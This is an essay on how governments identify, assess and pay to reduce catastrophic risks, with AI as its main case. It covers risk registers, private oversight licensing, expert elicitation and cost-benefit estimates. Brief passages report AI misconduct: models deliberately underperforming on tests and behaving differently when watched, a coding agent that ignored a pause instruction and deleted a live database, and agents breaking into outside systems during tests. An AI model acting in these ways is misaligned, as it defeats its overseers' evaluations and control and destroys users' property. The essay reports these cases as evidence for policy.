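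Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how governments respond to a particular threatening object. Astronomers discovered it in late December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) recounts that observations in January gave it a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. Once the chance passed 1 percent, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued a formal notice. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent in February, and further observations brought it close to zero within days.

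The warning system worked quickly and across borders, but it needed little more than telescope time. Nobody had to pay for a deflection mission or decide which country would launch one. NASA changed the path of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but space officials say they have no deflection system ready. 2024 YR4 was only about 60 metres wide, big enough to destroy a city but too small to count towards the 2005 target.

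When the world relies on one country for protection, budget cuts or repairs there can leave everyone less protected. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance to within a few metres, and in 2021 it helped rule out Apophis hitting Earth in 2068. Only a handful of antennas have ever transmitted radar signals for such measurements, and all but three belong to NASA's Deep Space Network, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). The Arecibo telescope stopped working in 2020, and NASA's 70-metre antenna at Goldstone is under maintenance.

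Asteroid risk is easier for a government to address than AI risk in one important respect. No company makes money from asteroids, so the government only has to spend money, whereas an AI law has to restrain companies and possibly rival countries.

### What national governments can do

National governments have four powers that firms, states and international bodies mostly lack.

A national government can compel disclosure from every developer in the country, while a private auditor normally sees only what its client has agreed to show. States can compel disclosure too, as California and New York already do for large developers, so this power alone doesn't make the task national. But a national government can also decide what competitors may tell each other. Ball points out that AI companies may avoid sharing safety information for fear of an antitrust investigation. In his interview with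 The Cognitive Revolution, he showed interest in having the Federal Trade Commission declare in advance that it wouldn't treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel. That would address the race between firms more directly than another audit would.

National governments can use classified intelligence. An intelligence agency may know which group is looking for a pathogen, or which software flaw a foreign state is exploiting, and it can test an AI model against that knowledge without publishing it. A recent US executive order set up a voluntary 30-day programme for testing models before release, run mainly by the intelligence community. A state-level agency or private auditor would have trouble copying such tests without the same secrets.

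National governments can **control borders and exports**. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ball thinks these controls have worked reasonably well, but he also describes how smuggling and indirect access led officials to widen them within about two years, until they covered large data centres and the most advanced models around the world.

National governments can fund protection through general taxation. California could in principle have bought NEO Surveyor for about $40 per resident, but almost nine in ten Americans would have benefited without paying. A national tax shares the cost among everyone in the country, though people abroad still pay nothing. International bodies can pool contributions, but they generally have to ask their members for the money.

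These powers stop at the border. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian Labor politician Andrew Leigh argues that no country can fully protect itself from engineered pandemics or unaligned AI by acting alone. An American testing rule would not apply to a foreign laboratory that published its model for anyone to download, and users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards cheaply. Ball considers the Chinese company DeepSeek's models partial evidence that export controls can't stop a rival from building frontier AI.

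Strict rules can also drive the activity abroad. Barrett warns that if only a few countries limit emissions, high-emitting industries may move to countries that don't. A large country can reduce this problem in AI by applying its rules to every company that sells there, but a freely available model can reach users there without being sold. AI safety institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, have begun collaborating on research and testing. Such cooperation can spread good tests, but each government still has to require its own developers to use them.

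### Why governments neglect prevention

Voters give politicians a reason to wait until a disaster happens before spending money on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county returns from the 1988 to 2004 US presidential elections with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

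The study is an observational comparison of counties, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. It also covers disasters like floods and storms, which voters experience fairly often. Politicians probably get even less credit for preventing a pandemic that nobody has seen. But if the government required AI developers to test their models, the developers would pay for most of the testing, not the public. That makes such a requirement easier to sustain than a telescope or a vaccine stockpile.

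The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives a broader explanation in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and rare global disasters give them none. They also tend to go numb at large numbers of deaths, so a million deaths don't feel a thousand times as bad as a thousand. The threat of punishment deters nobody if the disaster destroys the courts and governments that would impose it. Wiener notes that experts worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts do about familiar dangers.

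Wiener leaves room for government action, and thinks the best argument for acting early is that governments can't learn from experience. But he warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so a government could do harm by acting out of fear as well as by being complacent.

Leigh's explanation for underinvestment has five parts:

1. Future generations have the most to lose from extinction, but they can't vote or pay for protection.
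2. Each country can hope that another will pay.
3. New capabilities bring companies profits and states strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to others.
4. Nobody has a long record from which to estimate the risk. The yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, which lets governments plan their spending on firefighters. No such figure exists for an engineered pandemic.
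5. Successful prevention is invisible, and a voter gains almost nothing from studying a global risk that one vote can't change.

Leigh is writing about human extinction, a much narrower category than catastrophic risk in most laws. His first point is weaker for a disaster that kills a million people now, since those people can vote. The other four still apply, and COVID-19 illustrates the last of them. Governments had seen from several outbreaks, including SARS and Ebola, what a new disease could do, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity.

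An Independent Institute review of an earlier book by Leigh describes him as arguing that private individuals underestimate extreme events, so well-functioning governments have to fill the gap. But the same individuals elect those governments, which creates a tension in his position. Leigh could reply that a government can employ experts and pass a law that outlasts the public's attention. The asteroid search only partly supports that reply, because the 2005 law did outlast public attention, but the money to carry it out arrived slowly.

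AI enforcement has a similar problem. Ball says that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip controls, lacks the funding to do the job properly and works with outdated computer systems, despite frequent support from both parties in Congress. A legislature that gives an agency a new duty should therefore probably also fund it from a source that doesn't depend on a yearly vote, such as fees from developers.

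This evidence shows that governments do too little, but not that an alternative would do better. Firms have most of the same reasons to do too little, and limited liability and competition with rivals give them more.

### When the government is the danger

A more serious objection is that governments themselves create catastrophic risks. Leigh distinguishes three routes to a biological catastrophe: laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes and terrorism. Limiting access to dangerous tools can work well against terrorists, but states have trained staff, money and secrecy, so they can often get around simple controls.

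He cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. In 1979, an anthrax release from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, according to an investigation published in 1994 by the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues. Past deaths are a poor guide to the worst case, and terrorists may become more capable, but a law aimed only at companies and their customers would not have prevented the Sverdlovsk release.

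A government could also misuse the control it acquires for the sake of safety. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. He particularly objects to the secrecy of the new testing programme, under which intelligence agencies could test models that the public doesn't know exist against standards that nobody may disclose. Intelligence agencies are useful as testers because they can work in secret, so a legislature can't simply ban secrecy, but it could let a court or a congressional committee see the tests.

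Officials have already used related powers abruptly. Ball says the government imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, which confirmed foreign partners' fears that the Americans would switch the models off when angry. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that even if one person could release a pandemic that killed billions, mass surveillance would be worth having only if a government used it to stop the pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterwards. It calls both conditions unlikely under any familiar form of government, and suggests that very good vaccines might solve the problem without surveillance.

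This is a strong argument against surveilling everyone, but a weaker one against inspecting a few large companies. If a government declines to take power over AI, others will still hold it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that if governments respond as slowly as usual, private organisations will take over public tasks, including protection against AI misuse. People who distrust an elected government may not consider private organisations any safer.

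### Private oversight under a public licence

Ball's 2025 proposal is meant to avoid both an unchecked industry and a single powerful regulator. A government commission would license several private oversight bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by customers misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

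The commission could also revoke an oversight body's licence. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

Ball opposes a single regulator partly because many groups would lobby it. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could all ask for rules that limit AI products competing with their work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also expects private bodies to hire and adopt new technology faster than a government regulator would, and philanthropists to help fund them.

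The earlier example of an $800 billion developer shows a weakness in the voluntary design. Because the developer is judgment-proof and could not pay for the full $5 trillion disaster, lawsuits over it would cost the developer at most $0.8 billion a year on average, and protection from them is worth no more than that. If an oversight body required the $2 billion precaution, the developer would be better off outside the scheme, unless the certificate and protection from smaller lawsuits were worth at least another $1.2 billion a year.

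Certification might be worth that much to AI companies. Ball expects they will depend on their reputations when they sell to large corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. But those customers care most about failures that would hurt their own business, so they might not insist on expensive precautions against a pandemic.

Ball also considers protecting developers only from claims over smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for catastrophes but would have less reason to join.

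Stout thinks such bodies would reorganise state oversight around new intermediaries rather than replace it, because they would need government licences, access to companies' systems, and the authority to demand information and withdraw certificates. The companies would also pay the bodies that judge them, as banks and other issuers pay credit-rating agencies.

Stout is right about the powers, though Ball openly describes his proposal as a hybrid of public and private. Private bodies could write tests, inspect developers and revise their standards without waiting for Congress. They couldn't control exports, and they would need the government's help to use classified intelligence. If joining were voluntary, they also couldn't bind a developer that preferred to race. A national government that relied on them would still have to do those tasks itself.

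Ball wrote the proposal before he moved to OpenAI, but it would protect the company from lawsuits, so legislators who hear him defend it today have a reason to ask for a second opinion on the legal protection.

He designed the scheme for physical injury and property loss, but would let legislators add algorithmic bias. If they did, they would also have to protect certified developers from civil rights claims. A job applicant whom a biased model ranked too low might then get an audit of the model but lose the right to sue its developer.

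## Identifying the risks that qualify

A legislature that gives the national government this job must also specify which risks it covers. Governments already compile lists of national dangers, and the same methods can identify risks that special rules might cover. These lists are mostly based on how much harm an event would do. The case for regulation also depends on whether firms would prevent the event on their own, so a risk's place on a national list isn't enough to justify regulating it.

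### The procedure

1. Gather candidate hazards from departments, scientists, industry and intelligence agencies.
2. Write a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each one.
3. Estimate how likely the scenario is within a fixed period, and how much harm it would do.
4. State how confident the assessors are in each estimate.
5. Set a date for review, or name an event that will trigger one.

A likelihood means little unless it refers to a specific scenario. A mild pandemic, for example, is much likelier than one that kills hundreds of thousands of people. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), from the department that coordinates British emergency planning, defines the reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely variations. This keeps planners from preparing for implausible scenarios. But tail risks are by definition unlikely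 extremes, so step 2 can exclude some of them before anyone has scored them.

### The UK register

The British government keeps a classified assessment of national risks and publishes an external version. The latest external version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

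Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which estimates its likelihood and impact. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the estimates. The owner scores impact under seven headings, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines them into one figure. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives the scales, with deaths and cost as examples of impact:

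| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact. The pandemic entry shows how this works:

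- **Hazard:** "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified yet.
- **Scenario:** up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The Cabinet Office assumed in the 2023 edition that neither changes in behaviour nor government action would slow the spread, and arrived at up to 840,000 deaths.
- **Likelihood:** 5 to 25 percent within five years, a score of 4.
- **Impact:** catastrophic, a score of 5.
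- **Review:** officials now reassess risks on a rolling basis and don't wait for the next edition.

The top impact score, 5, starts at 1,001 deaths, so a disaster of that size can get the same score as one that kills 840,000 people. The scale is useful for comparing floods with rail crashes, but it stops distinguishing between events at about the point where catastrophic risk begins. A legislature would need several more levels above 5.

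The likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, because threats from people change faster. A 4 percent chance of an attack within two years scores 3. If the threat stayed constant for five years, the chance would be about 10 percent, which scores 4. The government plots both kinds of risk on one chart, so attacks look somewhat less likely than they would on a common timescale.

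The register draws lines around each score to show how uncertain it is, and these lines can be very long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a new entry on the failure of digital systems has a likelihood from 1 percent to over 25 percent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Such wide ranges are an honest reflection of the uncertainty, but they hardly help anyone decide whether the risk should rank above a flood.

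Scores can also change a lot without a new disaster. In January 2025, the failure of water infrastructure was in the lowest impact row of the chart, but eighteen months later it was in the highest, next to the pandemic. The UK government attributes the rise to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. If officials can be this wrong about water infrastructure, their impact scores for new technologies deserve even less trust.

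AI has no score of its own because the government classes it as a *chronic* risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses those risks by another method. Chronic risks damage the economy, security or way of life over years, while *acute* risks are distinct events that need an emergency response. Officials must still consider how AI could worsen the acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier.

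In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already included them. Although the chronic label suits gradual job loss, it is a poor fit for a sudden loss of control, which would happen at a specific time and need an emergency response.

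### The US assessment

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The agencies turned to a research centre run by the think tank RAND, and RAND (2024) published the findings.

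The US threshold is far higher than the British one. The statutory definition, reproduced in AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, says a global catastrophic risk must be able to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Congress also chose the six hazards itself, so the researchers did not have to search for candidates, and a danger that Congress had not thought of could not be added.

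RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates the likelihood and consequences of risks only "where feasible". Such estimates are feasible for asteroids because astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits. No comparable survey exists for AI, which RAND treats largely as something that could worsen the other hazards and destabilise the systems societies depend on.

For all six hazards, the researchers also asked what drives the risk and whether it will probably change over the next decade. This is a sensible approach when a risk has no usable probability, because an analyst may have no idea whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 or 10 percent and still have good reasons to think it is rising. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk overall had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising, though not because of asteroids or supervolcanoes.

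The Act calls for a new report only every ten years, so a full successor isn't due until the 2030s. That is often enough for supervolcanoes. But ChatGPT had been public for about three weeks when the Act became law, and most of the technology's history could fall between reports.

### Evidence when there is no record of disasters

Officials can estimate the chance of a pandemic partly from past pandemics, but for AI catastrophes they need other evidence. It helps to know which part of a scenario each piece of evidence bears on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each scenario into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In a bioweapon scenario, the hazard is a model that can help make the weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

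**Capability tests** measure the hazard. In a 2024 RAND exercise, researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with a language model's help. The model made little difference. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask in *Dark Speculation* whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier plan or found another way to use the model.

Results like this also go out of date quickly. By 2025, several developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The tests could no longer support a claim of safety, but they didn't establish how much help, if any, a real attacker would get.

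Some tests become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. According to the World Internet Conference, METR cautions that its estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, according to research cited in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). Finding a dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence of a hazard than finding none is of safety.

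**Expert elicitation** means asking specialists for estimates in a structured way, often over several rounds so that they can revise their answers. It can cover the event and the consequence as well as the hazard. The largest recent example for AI involved 272 people from 37 countries over three rounds, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, if current trends continue, at 10 percent or more in 18 of 24 categories of AI risk.

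Taken literally, the estimates imply at least an 85 percent chance of one or more catastrophes within five years if the 18 risks are independent. If they all depend on the same underlying cause, the chance could be as low as 10 percent. Estimates for separate categories can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The number also depends heavily on what the study counted as catastrophic, which was, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The damage from Hurricane Katrina would have qualified. An AI failure that cost the world economy $100 billion is much easier to imagine than one that killed a million people, but the headline figure covers both. Other exercises draw the line elsewhere:

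| Exercise | Threshold for a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| UK government, top impact score | For example, over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion |
| Chin | For example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order |
| US Act of 2022 | Significant harm or setback to civilisation worldwide |

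The experts thought practical safeguards would make the harms less severe. Even so, they saw a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, and also from inequality and unemployment, environmental harm and the concentration of power. Their list doesn't settle the argument over narrow scope, because an advocate of narrow scope could answer that a $100 billion economic loss, though serious, is not the kind of catastrophe that special rules are for. The law's threshold would then have to give more weight to deaths than to economic losses.

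**Scientific panels** assess what the evidence supports. The main one for AI produces the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write. Although the 2026 edition, published in February, concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, it covers more than sudden disasters. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last group includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

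The panel treats some facts as established. Criminals use AI for scams, and attackers use it in real cyber operations. Models increasingly behave differently when they detect they are being tested, and good test results before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. The panel is less sure whether AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders, or how much practical help models give to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Experts disagree most about loss of control. The panel thinks current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas.

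The World Internet Conference, whose contributors include many Chinese companies and universities, also finds that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. This agreement across rival countries makes the uncertainty harder to dismiss as one side's lobbying.

**Reports of precursor incidents** come closest to an ordinary accident record. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. Nobody died, but the incident showed that an agent could ignore an instruction and destroy something valuable, and the platform responded by separating test databases from live ones. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, are more serious examples. A regulator with a thousand such reports could see which failures were becoming more common.

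Few governments collect these reports well. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, Mehta finds that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor the government's AI testing centre has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents. These agencies therefore mostly see what companies choose to report.

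### Risks that nobody has listed yet

All of these methods work on dangers that somebody has already described, but Carpenter and colleagues also consider dangers that nobody has. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who infer future risks only from past experience count only the first kind, a tendency the paper calls the *Lucretius problem*.

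Its mathematics comes from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, and each causes a loss of random size. If *N(t)* catastrophes happen by time *t*, the total loss is *X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)*, where each *Z* is the loss from one catastrophe. In the simplest version, the average yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a familiar kind of AI failure happens once in 10 years and costs $10 billion, a kind that people have imagined but not yet seen happens once in 200 years and costs $1 trillion, and a kind nobody has imagined happens once in 500 years and costs $2 trillion. The average yearly losses are $1 billion, $5 billion and $4 billion, for a total of $10 billion. An analyst who relies on history would report $1 billion, and one who also includes imagined events would report $6 billion.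 Analysts can't include the remaining $4 billion until someone thinks of the third kind of failure.

The proposed remedy is to deliberately imagine more events. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and what it would cost, and the two teams repeat the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one data request, the federal government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

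Keeping the teams apart matters because a vivid story feels more probable than it is. If a catastrophe needs five things to happen in turn, and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is about 3 percent. An underwriter who works through the steps can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it. A detailed story also shows where someone could stop the catastrophe.

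The weak point is the underwriting. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the losses from an attack they are given, so they never have to estimate how likely it is. For an unprecedented AI catastrophe, underwriters would be guessing too, even if they guessed more carefully than most people. The paper acknowledges that its process can't remove the deepest uncertainty. The practical benefit of the process is probably that people can dispute a written chain of events one step at a time, which they can't do with a bare percentage.

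### Mirror life

Scientists recently identified one such risk before the technology existed. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life mostly uses only one form of each. An organism built from the opposite forms would be *mirror life*. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

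In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could pose an unprecedented danger, and published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. The group included two Nobel laureates and people who had worked towards making mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had given up that work.

Their evidence was indirect. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might fail to control mirror bacteria for the same reason. Experiments with individual mirror-image molecules support parts of this argument, but nobody could test all of it without building the organism. The scientists thought the technology was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody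 create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe.

Researchers and policymakers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to do about mirror cells, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making them, but neither the meetings nor the recommendation binds laboratories. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, has defended that research as useful and still very far from a living cell. A ban on every mirror-image molecule would block possible medicines, but a ban on only finished organisms might come too late to enforce.

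If mirror cells are ten years away, the chance that they cause a disaster within five years is close to zero, so the British procedure would give the risk the lowest likelihood score or leave it out. By the time the score rose, several laboratories might know most of the steps for making one. A technology like this should be reviewed when it reaches a technical milestone, such as the first working part of a mirror cell, as well as on a regular schedule.

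Mirror life was also an easy case in one way, because no industry depended on it and the people who might have built it were among those who warned about it. AI developers have warned about their own technology too, but they already sell it and would lose far more by stopping than a scientist would by abandoning a research grant.

### How identification goes wrong

**Forecasters disagree widely.** In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a median chance of 12 percent that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions said about 2 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates remained far apart.

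A sixfold gap is big enough to change policy. In the earlier example of the $800 billion firm, the judgment-proof problem changed the firm's decision only if the yearly risk was between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 200, a roughly sixfold range. Two forecasters who differ by that much could put the risk at opposite ends of the range.

Past accuracy doesn't clearly favour either side. The forecasters with strong records, who were less worried about AI, gave it a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated its progress, the forecasters more so. But predicting progress in mathematics is a different task from predicting mass death, so this result is limited evidence about which group judges catastrophic risk better.

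Risk estimates sometimes differ because they describe different scenarios. In June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first assessment of the main health threats facing the country, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026) reports that the assessment puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25 percent. A month later, the national register gave 5 to 25 percent for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. Both could be right, because the register's scenario makes up to half the population ill and a milder pandemic is more likely. The percentages look contradictory when a newspaper prints them without the scenarios.

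Developers run most tests of their own models, hold the resulting data, and usually give outsiders less access. Mehta suggests weighting hours of testing by access, with 1.0 for someone who can examine the whole model and 0.2 for someone who can only type in questions like a customer. With these placeholder weights, an outside team that spends 500 hours asking questions has done the equivalent of 100 hours of testing with full access. A law that requires "independent testing" without specifying the level of access could result in testing with limited access.

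**Outsiders can't check secret evidence.** The British government groups some of its most sensitive risks and publishes only each group's average score. In 2025, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. Readers can't tell whether every kind of attack became less likely, or whether one became much less likely while another became more likely. Ministers have brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments. This partly solves the problem, but everyone else still has to trust the experts.

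**Lists of risks omit unfamiliar ones.** Before 2023, the British register based its pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza. Planners assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. The register had correctly ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks for years, but the pandemic that arrived was caused by a coronavirus. The government has since added more varied scenarios. It also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties and the loss of essential services, so that some of its plans will still work when the cause is not on the list.

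## Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

Once a government has identified a risk, it has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Economists usually start with the *expected loss*, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

To compare deaths with dollars, government agencies use the *value of a statistical life*. Economists estimate it from what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, and from how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, so it isn't the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

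### A disaster that kills 1 percent of a country

Suppose a country of 330 million people faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill 1 percent of them, and a precaution would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000.

1. The disaster would kill 3.3 million people.
2. The precaution removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of it, which prevents 1,650 deaths a year on average.
3. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $23.4 billion a year.

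The country should therefore pay up to $71 per person each year for the precaution. For the United States, that comes to less than a tenth of 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). The figure excludes injuries, economic damage and deaths abroad, so the precaution would be worth more if the probabilities were right.

The probabilities of an AI disaster are mostly guesses, and the estimated value of halving the risk changes in proportion to them. Halving it would be worth $2.3 billion a year if the original chance were 1 in 10,000, and $234 billion a year if it were 1 in 100.

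It often helps to start with the cost of a precaution and work out how high the risk must be to justify it. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk of this disaster is worth buying if the yearly risk is above about 1 in 12,000. Officials then only need to agree on whether the risk is above or below that threshold, not on its exact size.

Disagreement between experts isn't a reason to treat a risk as zero. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, and both seem equally credible, the average is about 1 in 200, which depends almost entirely on the more worried expert's estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives more influence to experts who exaggerate the risk, so a government that averages estimates has to be careful about whom it asks.

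### Jones on spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the same method to the chance that AI kills everyone. He begins with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit its spread, mostly by reducing economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death.

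In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If they spend *x*, the chance of extinction is

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

where *δ₀* is the risk if they spend nothing, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how effective the money is. His main case has these assumptions:

- The risk is 1 percent, and it arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
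- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9 percent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or the spending didn't work well enough.

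These percentages appear to come from a units error. The equations measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one year's. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years comes to $134,000 per person. In the main case, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The recommended spending is four times that, and more than what Jones says removing the entire risk would be worth.

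If the units were consistent, the main case would justify no spending, because even the first and most effective dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending would be worthwhile if, for example, the risk were 2 percent and money could remove 80 percent of it. The error is in the March 2025 draft, but Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, still reports an average of slightly more than 8 percent.

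Jones's starting point still holds after this correction. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth an enormous amount by the standards governments already use for road safety. But he can't show how much risk a dollar removes, because he assumes that number and nobody has measured it.

The value of a statistical life also can't be applied to risks of every size, because economists derive it from small ones, like the 5 in a million that the precaution in the worked example removes for each person. People who would pay $71 to avoid that risk might not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk.

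### Shulman and Thornley on ordinary cost-benefit rules

Some advocates of preventing catastrophe are *longtermists*, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many of them argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent huge numbers of future people from living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify policies too extreme for a democracy. If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today to reduce the risk even slightly. For instance, it might cut pensions and medical care to build self-sustaining underground colonies, which voters wouldn't accept.

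They argue that governments don't need the longtermist premise, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

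1. Each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in a global catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion.

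About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations.

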